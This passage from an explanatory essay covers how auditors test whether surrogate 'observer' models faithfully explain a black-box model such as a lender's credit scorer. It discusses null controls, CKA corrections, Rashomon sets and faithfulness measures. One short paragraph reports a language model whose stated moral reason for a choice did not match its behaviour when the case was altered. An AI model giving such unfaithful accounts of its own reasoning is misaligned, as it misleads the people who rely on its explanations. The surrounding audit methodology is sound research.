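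Abbasi also added an artificial clue that pointed to the correct class 90% of the time during training. Abbasi measured reliance on the clue as the drop in accuracy (macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 1) when it pointed to a wrong class instead of the right one. The drop was 0.103 for the teacher, 0.185 for the label-trained student and 0.196 for the distilled student. An auditor who studied the distilled student would have thought that the teacher relied on the clue almost twice as much as it did. The error comes from using a small network of this kind as the student, since the label-trained student relied on the clue nearly as much without a teacher.

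Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, made similar comparisons with over 4,000 image, sound and text models. Their controls were networks trained without a teacher but from the teacher's starting weights, and students whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability. Students that copied a real teacher were often only marginally more similar to it than the controls were, and the difference varied between datasets. Where the difference was substantial, it tended to be larger on inputs the teacher got wrong.

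That is a problem when compressing a model but useful when auditing one. Accurate models agree on right answers anyway, but a model is less likely to match the black box's mistakes by accident. The officer could look at approved applicants who later defaulted and check whether the observer's scores match the lender's more closely than the repayment model's do.

### Chance similarity between representations

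Representation scores can be high by chance when there are few inputs and many dimensions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most pairs of unrelated random inputs are nearly perpendicular. The two tables of similarities that CKA compares then look alike regardless of what the networks compute, with large numbers where each input is compared with itself and small ones elsewhere. If two layers of *d* units contain only independent random numbers, their linear CKA on *n* inputs is about *d* / (*n* + *d*). With 512 units, that is 0.51 on 500 applications, 0.09 on 5,000 and 0.01 on 50,000. Real activations usually vary along fewer directions than there are units, so the inflation is smaller, but the officer can't tell how much smaller without measuring it.

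Searching for the best-matching layers raises the score further. A 12-layer network and a 6-layer observer have 72 pairs of layers. If each unrelated pair independently had a 5% chance of passing a threshold, at least one would pass 98% of the time. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper models still have more pairs that could pass by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects with a procedure that works for any similarity measure:

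1. Calculate the score *s* for the real data. If the result will be the best of several layer pairs, *s* is that best score.
2. Shuffle one model's inputs, so that its activations for each applicant line up with the other model's activations for somebody else. Apply the same shuffle to every layer, calculate the scores again and, if step 1 involved a search, repeat the search.
3. Do this many times. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their controlled tests.
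4. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the score at the 95% point as the threshold *τ*. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
5. The corrected score is (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or zero if that is negative.

A raw score of 0.8 becomes 0.78 if *τ* is 0.1, and 0.33 if *τ* is 0.7. Repeating the search in step 2 is essential, because correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the best pair still inflates the result.

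Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge, even between models of images and models of text. Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. But the correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours the two models share. With this many inputs, two models would share only about 1% of those neighbours by chance, however wide the models are.

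The evidence still supports the claim that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close neighbours, but little evidence remains that they converge on the same overall arrangement. The officer could reasonably use a nearest-neighbour measure alongside CKA, especially with only a few hundred applications.

Agreement that beats a shuffled baseline is still weak evidence. *PhysSAE* (2026), which looks for physical concepts inside networks that solve equations, found that every smooth concept easily passed a shuffling test because shuffling destroys smoothness. It instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as null controls. Shuffling applicants is similarly weak, since any two networks that respond to income will agree more than a shuffled pair. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which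 standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It collects cases in which attributions, circuits and other methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends running the whole analysis on such networks as a check.

### Noise and the amount of training data

Two networks of the same design can also differ because their training data were noisy. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples of the same task. For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn. When there are more training examples than input dimensions, it is

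*ρ* = SNR / (SNR + 1 / (*α* − 1))

Here SNR is the strength of the real pattern relative to the noise, and *α* is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. With an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.83 at *α* = 2 but only 0.33 at *α* = 1.1. With an SNR of 1, the correlations are 0.50 and 0.09. At *α* = 1 the network has just enough freedom to fit every example, noise included, and the correlation is zero.

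Nonlinear networks and image classifiers followed the same pattern, except that their similarity dipped around this point without reaching zero. Adding data can therefore lower the similarity before raising it. Umar and Laio also found groups of networks with the same test error but different degrees of similarity, so we can't infer how similar two networks are from their accuracy.

Noise in the repayment labels complicates the comparison with a model trained on them. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on illness and luck, while the lender's network always gives the same application the same score. The label-trained model could resemble the lender's network less just because its targets are noisier. A fairer control is an extra observer trained on the outputs of a different credit model, much as Abbasi's students of A served as a check on the students of B.

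### Testing the test with false correspondences

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often a similarity test passes correspondences known to be false. It uses four pairings of a layer in one Pythia language model with a layer in a larger one. For each pairing, the researchers fitted a linear map from the first layer's activations to the second's, then made five false versions of the map. A map passed the test if it predicted the second layer's activations on new text with an *R*² above 0.5, or if the CKA between the layers was above 0.5.

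In the intervention test, the researchers changed the activations at one position in the first model, used the map to translate the change, and applied the result to the second model. They then measured the correlation between the changes in the two models' outputs over many such interventions. A median correlation above 0.2 counted as a pass.

| Map | Median *R*² | Median CKA | Passed similarity test | Median output correlation | Passed intervention test |
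|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.82 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 | 4 of 4 |
| Inputs paired at random | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Genuine map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | −0.01 | 0 of 4 |
| Random target with matching covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.01 | 0 of 4 |
| Untrained second model | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 |

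Of the 20 false maps, 12 passed the similarity test and none passed the intervention test. Results were similar for protein models, where 12 of 15 false maps passed the similarity test and none passed the intervention test.

The 12 passes occurred partly because CKA doesn't use the proposed map. It compares only the two sets of activations, so rotating the map can't change the score. *R*² alone would have passed only 2 of the 20. CKA was correct that the two trained models had similar representations, and it correctly gave a low score when one model was untrained. But even a high CKA score can't support a claim that a particular direction in the observer corresponds to a particular direction in the black box.

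### What a pass is worth

The share of null controls that pass a test determines how much a pass should change anyone's mind. Let *π* be the probability of a real match before the test, *t* the share of real matches that pass and *f* the share of nulls that pass. After a pass, the probability of a real match is

*πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

If all real matches pass, the results are as follows.

| Share of nulls that pass | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
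|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 63% | 29% |
| 5% | 95% | 83% |

Passing a test that 60% of nulls also pass, such as the similarity test, barely changes a probability that starts at 50%. The first row describes the officer's original problem, because a tree that uses the wrong feature passes every check of outputs on the lender's file. More checks of the same kind leave the probability at 50%.

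The intervention test looks far better, but it was tried on only 20 nulls and 4 genuine maps. Even if the trials were independent, zero passes among the 20 nulls would be compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 14%, and four passes among the 4 genuine maps with a rate as low as 47%. At those two rates, a pass would raise the probability that a map is genuine from 50% to 77%.

The nulls also have to resemble the mistakes that the analyst fears. In another experiment in the null-control study, the researchers labelled features inside language models with the word that most often followed them. All 16 nulls failed the labelling test, scoring at most 1.2 against a threshold of 4. But when the researchers removed each of 405 labelled features, only 45% of the removals specifically harmed prediction of the feature's word, compared with 0.5% for matched controls. Some of the others had an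 effect when switched on, but 30% had support from neither intervention, so the nulls had been too easy. For the officer, a useful null is an observer that matches the lender's decisions but uses the wrong feature.

### Training several observers

The officer can test whether the outputs determine the explanation by training several observers, using different random starting weights for neural networks and different samples for trees. The officer keeps the observers that match the black box about equally well and compares their attributions, filling in missing features independently because conditional filling would hide the differences. If one observer relies on the address and another on the job, matching the outputs does not determine the reasoning, and at least one observer gives a wrong explanation of the black box.

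A Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and compared their SHAP values on cases where all five chose the same label. Over 93,510 comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.572, and 35.4% of the correlations were below 0.5.

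| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement. Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements, because the main experiment used one SHAP method for trees and another for logistic regression. The gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement was 0.261 with SHAP but only 0.078 with LIME. Thackshanaramana also reports that XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had identical attributions, and treats this as proof that training randomness plays no part. But XGBoost's default settings don't sample rows or features at random, so changing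 the seed probably produced the same model each time.

The result for pairs of neural networks is more relevant to the officer because it shows large differences within a single type of model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) supports this result, finding that networks that differed only in their starting weights often had markedly different attributions even when they predicted the same class. On image datasets, narrowing the permitted margin of error had little effect. This suggests that selecting only the most accurate observers may not make their explanations agree.

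Different models can agree on which feature matters most. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined 27 models of wine quality from two model families, and LIME almost always gave them the same top feature. With SHAP, the top features differed in 10–12% of comparisons across the study's two datasets, so some of the agreement may be due to LIME.

Most of these models learned from true labels. Observers of one black box might agree more if it returns probabilities, which give them more information to learn from than labels do. But they can still be unstable. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that a tree trained to copy a black box may reflect the particular sample more than the black box, and proposes generating enough artificial data that the same tree would nearly always result. The resulting explanation is repeatable but can still be wrong. If two columns are identical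 and the tree-fitting software always picks the first, every tree will use the first column, even if the lender's model uses the second.

Thackshanaramana also proposes a reliability score for individual cases, the average rank correlation over all pairs of models. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89.2% of the time on cases where the four scored above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time where they scored below 0.5. The cut-offs come from those datasets, but the officer could use the same calculation to find the applicants whose explanations depend most on which observer training happened to produce.

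### An audit with known answers

Planting a known flaw in a black box tests whether an audit can find it. Liu and Yang did this with the stroke models described earlier. They trained eight clean models on data from a large clinical trial, using four model types and two outcomes, and made three flawed copies of each. One copy predicted too low a risk for one group of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The language model, GPT-6 Astra, audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which were flawed.

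Its observers had an average *R*² of 0.976, slightly above the 0.959 of the analyst's simpler observers. The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. A purpose-written script found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model had some help too, since its instructions named the three kinds of problem.

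The auditor found the flaws by looking for them, and the *R*² doesn't explain its success. The wrong predictions affected 6–13% of patients and were off by one unit of log-odds. An observer that missed a flaw affecting a tenth of patients would add at most 0.1 to its average error, which was already 0.126.

In the 24 runs on clean models, which serve as null controls, the auditor reported at least one problem 21 times. If half of all models were flawed and every flawed model prompted a report, a report would raise the probability of a flaw only to 53%. Checking the first problem on each list by querying the model gives stronger evidence. That problem was the planted flaw in 68 of 72 runs on flawed models, while on clean models it passed the check in 6 of 24 runs. A pass would then raise the probability to about 79%. The six problems that passed on clean models were real but unplanted irregularities,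 so the auditor had described those models correctly.

### A protocol

1. Write down the claim to test, such as "the model penalises recent moves", along with the measure, the pass mark and the test applications. Include realistic applicants who have moved or changed jobs but not both.
2. Measure the black box twice to find the ceiling.
3. Train a model of the observer's form on the true outcomes and, if possible, another on the outputs of a different black box.
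4. Train at least five observers from different starting points or samples, keep those that match the black box about equally well, and compare their attributions. If they disagree about the feature in the claim, get the black box's outputs on applications that separate the candidates and train again.
5. Score the observers and the comparison models against the black box in exactly the same way. For representations, correct for chance and for any search over layers.
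6. Build several stand-in black boxes with known reasoning, and pair each with observers that use the right feature and observers that use the wrong one. Count how many of each pass, and put the two rates into the formula.
7. Change the feature in the claim on real applications and query the black box. If the internals of both models are open, make matching changes inside them as well. If neither is possible, record the claim as untested.
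8. Report the score together with the floor, the ceiling, the comparison models' scores and the share of wrong observers that passed.

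## What can be concluded when the observer is only an approximation

People who explain a black box through an observer assume that models that behave alike also work alike. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that many tests of whether an explanation is faithful to a model rely on this assumption, usually without stating it. Their version, which they call the Model Assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They stated it explicitly so that researchers could debate it in later work.

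### Testing the assumption

If "the same reasoning" means the same calculation in every detail, then models with the same reasoning make the same predictions. Two models that give different outputs for the same input must therefore differ somewhere in their calculations, but the difference may be small. Suppose the vendor's model refuses people who have lived at their address for less than 12 months, and an observer uses a cutoff of 13 months. The two models disagree about some applicants, but most people would say that they reason in the same way.

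Two models can make the same predictions but reason differently, just as two sorting methods can produce the same result through different steps. Selection sort finds the smallest number in a list, swaps it into first place and repeats this with the rest. Insertion sort takes the numbers in turn and inserts each one in order among those it has already sorted. Both methods give the same result for every list. Starting from 3, 2, 1, selection sort swaps the 3 and the 1, which puts the list in order, while insertion sort first produces 2, 3, 1. On 1,000 numbers that are already in order, insertion sort makes 999 comparisons and selection sort makes 499,500. Anyone who studied one method to explain the other would be right about every output but wrong about the steps and the running time.

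Attributions computed only from outputs can't reveal this kind of difference, because they are identical for any two models that give the same output on every possible input.

Jacovi and Goldberg use the assumption to derive two rules for judging explanations. One is that an explanation is unfaithful if it makes different decisions from the model it explains. This rule applies to explanations that can make decisions themselves, such as the compliance officer's tree, and it is why researchers measure output fidelity. The rule is sound but so strict that a tree that agrees with the model in 97% of cases fails it.

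The other rule is that an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same decisions. This rule depends on the false half of the assumption, and it can count against a good method. In the two-feature loan example, Shapley values with independent filling correctly distinguish two models that agree on everyone in the file, so they count as unfaithful under this rule. Shapley values with conditional filling don't show the difference, so they pass. If "the same decisions" has to cover every possible applicant, the rule no longer counts against independent filling, because the models disagree about someone who has moved without changing jobs. But nobody can check every possible input, and an accurate description of the two sorting methods would still break the rule.

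### Networks that their outputs give away

For some neural networks, the assumption is nearly true. In *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) proved that if two networks of tanh units, whose output is an S-shaped curve, have no idle units and compute exactly the same function, then all the differences between them come from symmetries of the curve. For example, tanh(−*t*) = −tanh(*t*), so reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit doesn't change the function the network computes.

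Other units leave more freedom. A clipped unit *ρ* returns its input when the input is between 0 and 1, returns 0 below that range and returns 1 above it, so *ρ*(*t*) = ½*ρ*(2*t*) + ½*ρ*(2*t* − 1). A designer can use this equation repeatedly to replace one unit with two, which gives infinitely many networks of different sizes with identical outputs.

An analyst can sometimes recover a network's weights by querying it. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (2021) proves this for a small network of rectified units, which return zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. The output bends wherever a unit switches on, so the analyst can identify the units by finding the bends. For example, the function 2 × max(0, *x* − 3) bends at 3, where its slope changes from 0 to 2. The analyst can find the bend and the slopes by querying, but can't distinguish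 this network from 1 × max(0, 2*x* − 6), which is the same function. The weights can therefore be recovered only up to this kind of rescaling and the order of the units.

Training observers on a black box's outputs can sometimes reproduce what is inside it. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) trained several student networks, each larger than necessary, to imitate a target network, then looked for weights that recurred across students. These were the target's own weights, up to sign or scaling. The method recovered both shallow and deep networks, with less than 10% more units per layer than the target had.

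The recovery results don't help the compliance officer much, because they compare networks built from the same kind of unit, and a decision tree has no network weights. Even if the tree matched a network's outputs perfectly, it would reach them by applying a series of tests instead of adding up weighted inputs. The officer also has outputs for only a limited set of applicants. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that their result requires the function's values on its entire domain, and that a finite sample can only increase the number of networks that fit.

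A close match is also much weaker than an exact one. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, give this example of a network with two rectified units:

*k* × max(0, *kx*₁) − *k* × max(0, *kx*₁ − *x*₂/*k*²)

When both inputs are between −1 and 1, the two terms nearly cancel, and the output stays within 1/*k* of zero, which is what a network whose weights are all zero would output. With *k* = 100, the two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.01, yet any two-unit network that computes this function needs a weight of at least 100. The difference in weights grows as *k* increases, even though the outputs get closer. Berner and colleagues could rule out such cases for shallow networks, but only by restricting the weights and also requiring the two functions to have matching slopes, which an officer who sees only decisions can't measure.

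Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal outputs don't guarantee similar representations either. They also measured the effect in simulated pairs of models. As they increased the length of the label weights from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between the representations, which is 1 for a perfect linear match, never rose above 0.001.

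A follow-up paper offers a partial remedy. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that closely matching logits do guarantee similar final representations. A small KL divergence guarantees closely matching logits only if neither model ever gives a label a probability below some minimum *τ*:

average squared logit distance ≤ (4(log *τ*)² / *τ*) × KL divergence

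If *τ* is 0.001, even a divergence of 0.0001 allows a squared distance of up to 19, which is too loose to be useful. In the paper's experiments, students trained to match logits preserved more of the teacher's representation than students trained with the usual KL loss. An analyst with full probabilities could train the observer this way. But the guarantee wouldn't cover a typical network that only approves or refuses, and neither would the earlier theorem about exact matches.

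### What agreement and disagreement can prove

Suppose the tree's explanation implies that a recent job change always raises the vendor's risk score. The officer takes a real application, alters only the job history, and gets the same score. That one result refutes the claim, but not the weaker claim that job changes raise the score for most applicants, which the officer would need a larger sample to test.

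A refutation is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. If the vendor returns decisions without scores, a refusal that persists after one problem is corrected is weak evidence against the explanation, because the applicant may have a second problem that is also enough for a refusal. A gap between the two models' attributions counts against the explanation only after the analyst has ruled out differences in units, background data and sampling as the cause.

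Agreement can't settle a general claim in the same way. If the officer tests 300 randomly chosen applications and finds no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. The sample also provides no evidence about kinds of applicant it didn't include.

Agreement between the observer and the black box also supports a claim only at the level the analyst measured. Ambsdorf (2023), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, illustrates this with two tiny models that each receive a pair of numbers. One returns the second number. The other returns −1 if the second number is zero and 1 otherwise. Both depend only on the second number, so their attributions point in the same direction, but they compute different things from it. Ambsdorf concludes that similar attributions are necessary but not sufficient for two models to reason the same way.

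Ambsdorf conjectures that consistently similar attributions across many complex tasks are sufficient in practice, because it is hard to think of a counterexample. This seems too optimistic, because models in null controls can agree closely even when neither has copied the other.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that different definitions of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. Readers therefore can't judge an auditor's claim that an explanation is faithful unless they know which test was used and what it assumes.

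Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading explanations instead of passing or failing them. An explanation simplifies the model, so it has to be wrong somewhere, and researchers who look for counterexamples will keep finding them. It is more useful to know which models, tasks and kinds of input the explanation is good enough for. The officer might find that the tree gives reliable reasons for applicants with heavy debts but not for people who have just moved. The officer could then use the tree for the first group and query the vendor's model directly for the second.

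### Combining the two scores

Output fidelity and attribution agreement can each be high or low, and the four combinations support different conclusions.

| Output fidelity | Attribution agreement | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The observer is a good guide to which inputs matter on cases like those tested. How the black box combines them is still unknown. |
| High | Low | The observer gets similar outputs from different inputs. It can predict decisions on similar cases, but its reasons are unreliable. |
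| Low | High | The models depend on similar inputs but treat them differently. The observer may identify the right factors, but it can't reliably predict decisions. |
| Low | Low | The observer has failed as a copy, and the analyst should draw no explanation from it. |

Two high scores are good evidence only if the attributions could have disagreed and if their agreement is higher than it would be for a model that never saw the black box's outputs. Conditional filling largely prevents the attributions from disagreeing.

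In the loan example, the observer model's outputs closely match those of the vendor's model, but the two models' attributions agree poorly. The officer's next step is to query the vendor's model about the applicants whose attributions differ most.

An observer can have low fidelity but high agreement when it is too simple to copy a threshold or an interaction between features. This can also happen because cosine similarity ignores size, as with Ambsdorf's two models, where one returns 3 and the other returns 1. The factors identified for a refused applicant may still be the right ones, but the officer should test each of them on the vendor's model before putting it in a letter.

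When both scores are low, the cause may be ordinary, such as a missing column in the data or training that stopped too early. Low scores alone don't show that the black box is unusually complicated.

### When the developer doesn't cooperate

A developer can alter a model so that its attributions change while its outputs on ordinary data stay the same. For example, a lender that wanted to hide its use of addresses could make its model appear to rely on income. Attribution agreement would then be higher for an observer that relies on income than for one that correctly relies on addresses.

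*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that several explanations can usually fit the same decision, with no agreed right answer to judge them against. A company can therefore pick one that the applicant and the examiner won't be able to contest, without having to target a particular explanation method.

An auditor in this position shouldn't rely on attributions the developer supplies, or let the developer choose the method and background data. Tests on realistic applications are better evidence, because their outputs are the decisions that real applicants would get. The auditor should choose the applications and also resubmit some past ones, to check that the developer hasn't provided a different model for the audit. If the developer supplies only a log, the auditor can't confirm the reasons for the decisions.

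### Is an imperfect copy worth having?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people shouldn't rely on explanations of black boxes in high-stakes decisions. If a readable copy matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, and if the match is imperfect, the copy is wrong about some people. She proposed making the decisions with a readable model from the start, which is often about as accurate. In the loan example, if the lender had used the officer's tree to make its decisions, the reason the officer gave the applicant would have been true.

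Rudin's advice is less useful to people who don't get to choose the model. A regulator or a rejected loan applicant has to deal with whatever model the lender uses. Readable models are also less accurate at some tasks, such as recognising images. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is readable needs testing too. For example, researchers once treated attention weights as a built-in explanation of language models, but later work cast doubt on this.

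*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends imperfect copies of a black box. Fleisher accepts that they work differently from the black box and sometimes disagree with it, but denies that this means they provide little understanding. Scientists learn a lot from models they know are false. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, treats gas molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another. It is still roughly accurate in many conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better. Its false assumptions make it simpler and show which details don't matter. Fleisher argues that LIME's linear models do the same for a black box by leaving out features that have little effect near the case in question.

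Physicists know when the gas law fails and have more accurate equations to check it against, but an analyst often has neither advantage with a black box. The vendor's model uses only the address, yet the officer's tree leaves it out, so a reader would naturally conclude that the address doesn't matter. Only a test on the vendor's model can show whether an omission is a harmless simplification or a mistake.

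Fleisher concedes that explanation models, like scientific models, should be trusted only if they predict successfully, and that existing explanation methods often disagree and can be manipulated. He also writes that a lender who gives low income as the reason for a refusal must tell the applicant truthfully what drove the decision. His defence is therefore stronger when explanations are used to understand a model in general than when they are used in letters to refused applicants.

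Müller and colleagues treat the observer as a scientific theory and avoid the problem by claiming only that it fits every recorded output. They also require its builders to document their choices and follow a stated policy for revising it. To demonstrate the approach, they wrote an algorithm that builds a set of rules for a neural network and repairs the rules as new observations arrive. Auditors, staff and customers could then consult the same record instead of commissioning separate explanations that may conflict.

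But many theories can fit the same record. In the lender's file, a rule about addresses and a rule about jobs both fit. Müller and colleagues would choose between them on practical grounds, such as compactness, which don't show which feature the vendor's model uses. An application from somebody who had moved without changing jobs would distinguish the two rules, but only if somebody thought to submit one. Müller and colleagues also assume that the black box stays fixed, so the builders would have to reconsider the record whenever the vendor retrained its model.

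A fourth view is that a good explanation helps people predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a measure and applied it to language models' explanations of their own answers. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess how the first will answer for a similar patient, both with and without seeing the explanation. The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

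NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the NSG is 25%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, the NSG, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The models' own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that an observer that gives the same answer as the black-box model may still not explain that answer as well as the black-box model would.

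In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

But a high NSG doesn't show that an explanation is true. Mayne and colleagues used real records for their similar cases, to keep them plausible. Moves and job changes always coincide in the lender's file, so the explanation "this model refuses people who have just changed jobs" would produce perfect predictions about a model that ignores jobs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues more generally that tests based only on outputs measure whether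 a model is consistent with itself, not whether an explanation describes its reasoning. A prediction test would still be valuable to the refused applicant if it included the changes they are considering, such as moving to a new flat while staying in the same job.

### Wording the conclusion

A careful auditor reports the test, the inputs and the level of the claim. The sentences below use invented figures to show how an auditor could do this for different kinds of evidence.

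| Evidence | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| The outputs match on past cases | "A tree based on time in job reproduces 97% of the recorded decisions. We do not know whether the vendor's model uses time in job." |
| Several observers agree, but nobody has queried the black box | "All five observers we trained rely on debt. The vendor's model may do so too, but we could not test this." |
| Attributions agree more than in the controls | "The model and the observer had the same top feature for 88% of 500 applications, compared with 61% for a model that never saw the vendor's outputs. The observer is a reasonable guide to which inputs matter for similar applicants." |
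| Changing the input changes the black box's output | "Adding a recent move raised the risk score on 190 of 200 realistic applications. The model penalises recent moves for most applicants like these." |
| Matching changes inside both models have matching effects | "Of the internal swaps that changed either network's decision, 94% changed both in the same way. The networks appear to use recent moves similarly, though other mechanisms could produce this result." |
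| A direct test contradicts the observer | "Changing only the time in job had no effect on the score for any of 200 applications. The tree's explanation is wrong for these applicants." |
| The developer supplied the attributions | "We could not check these attributions independently, so we draw no conclusion from them." |
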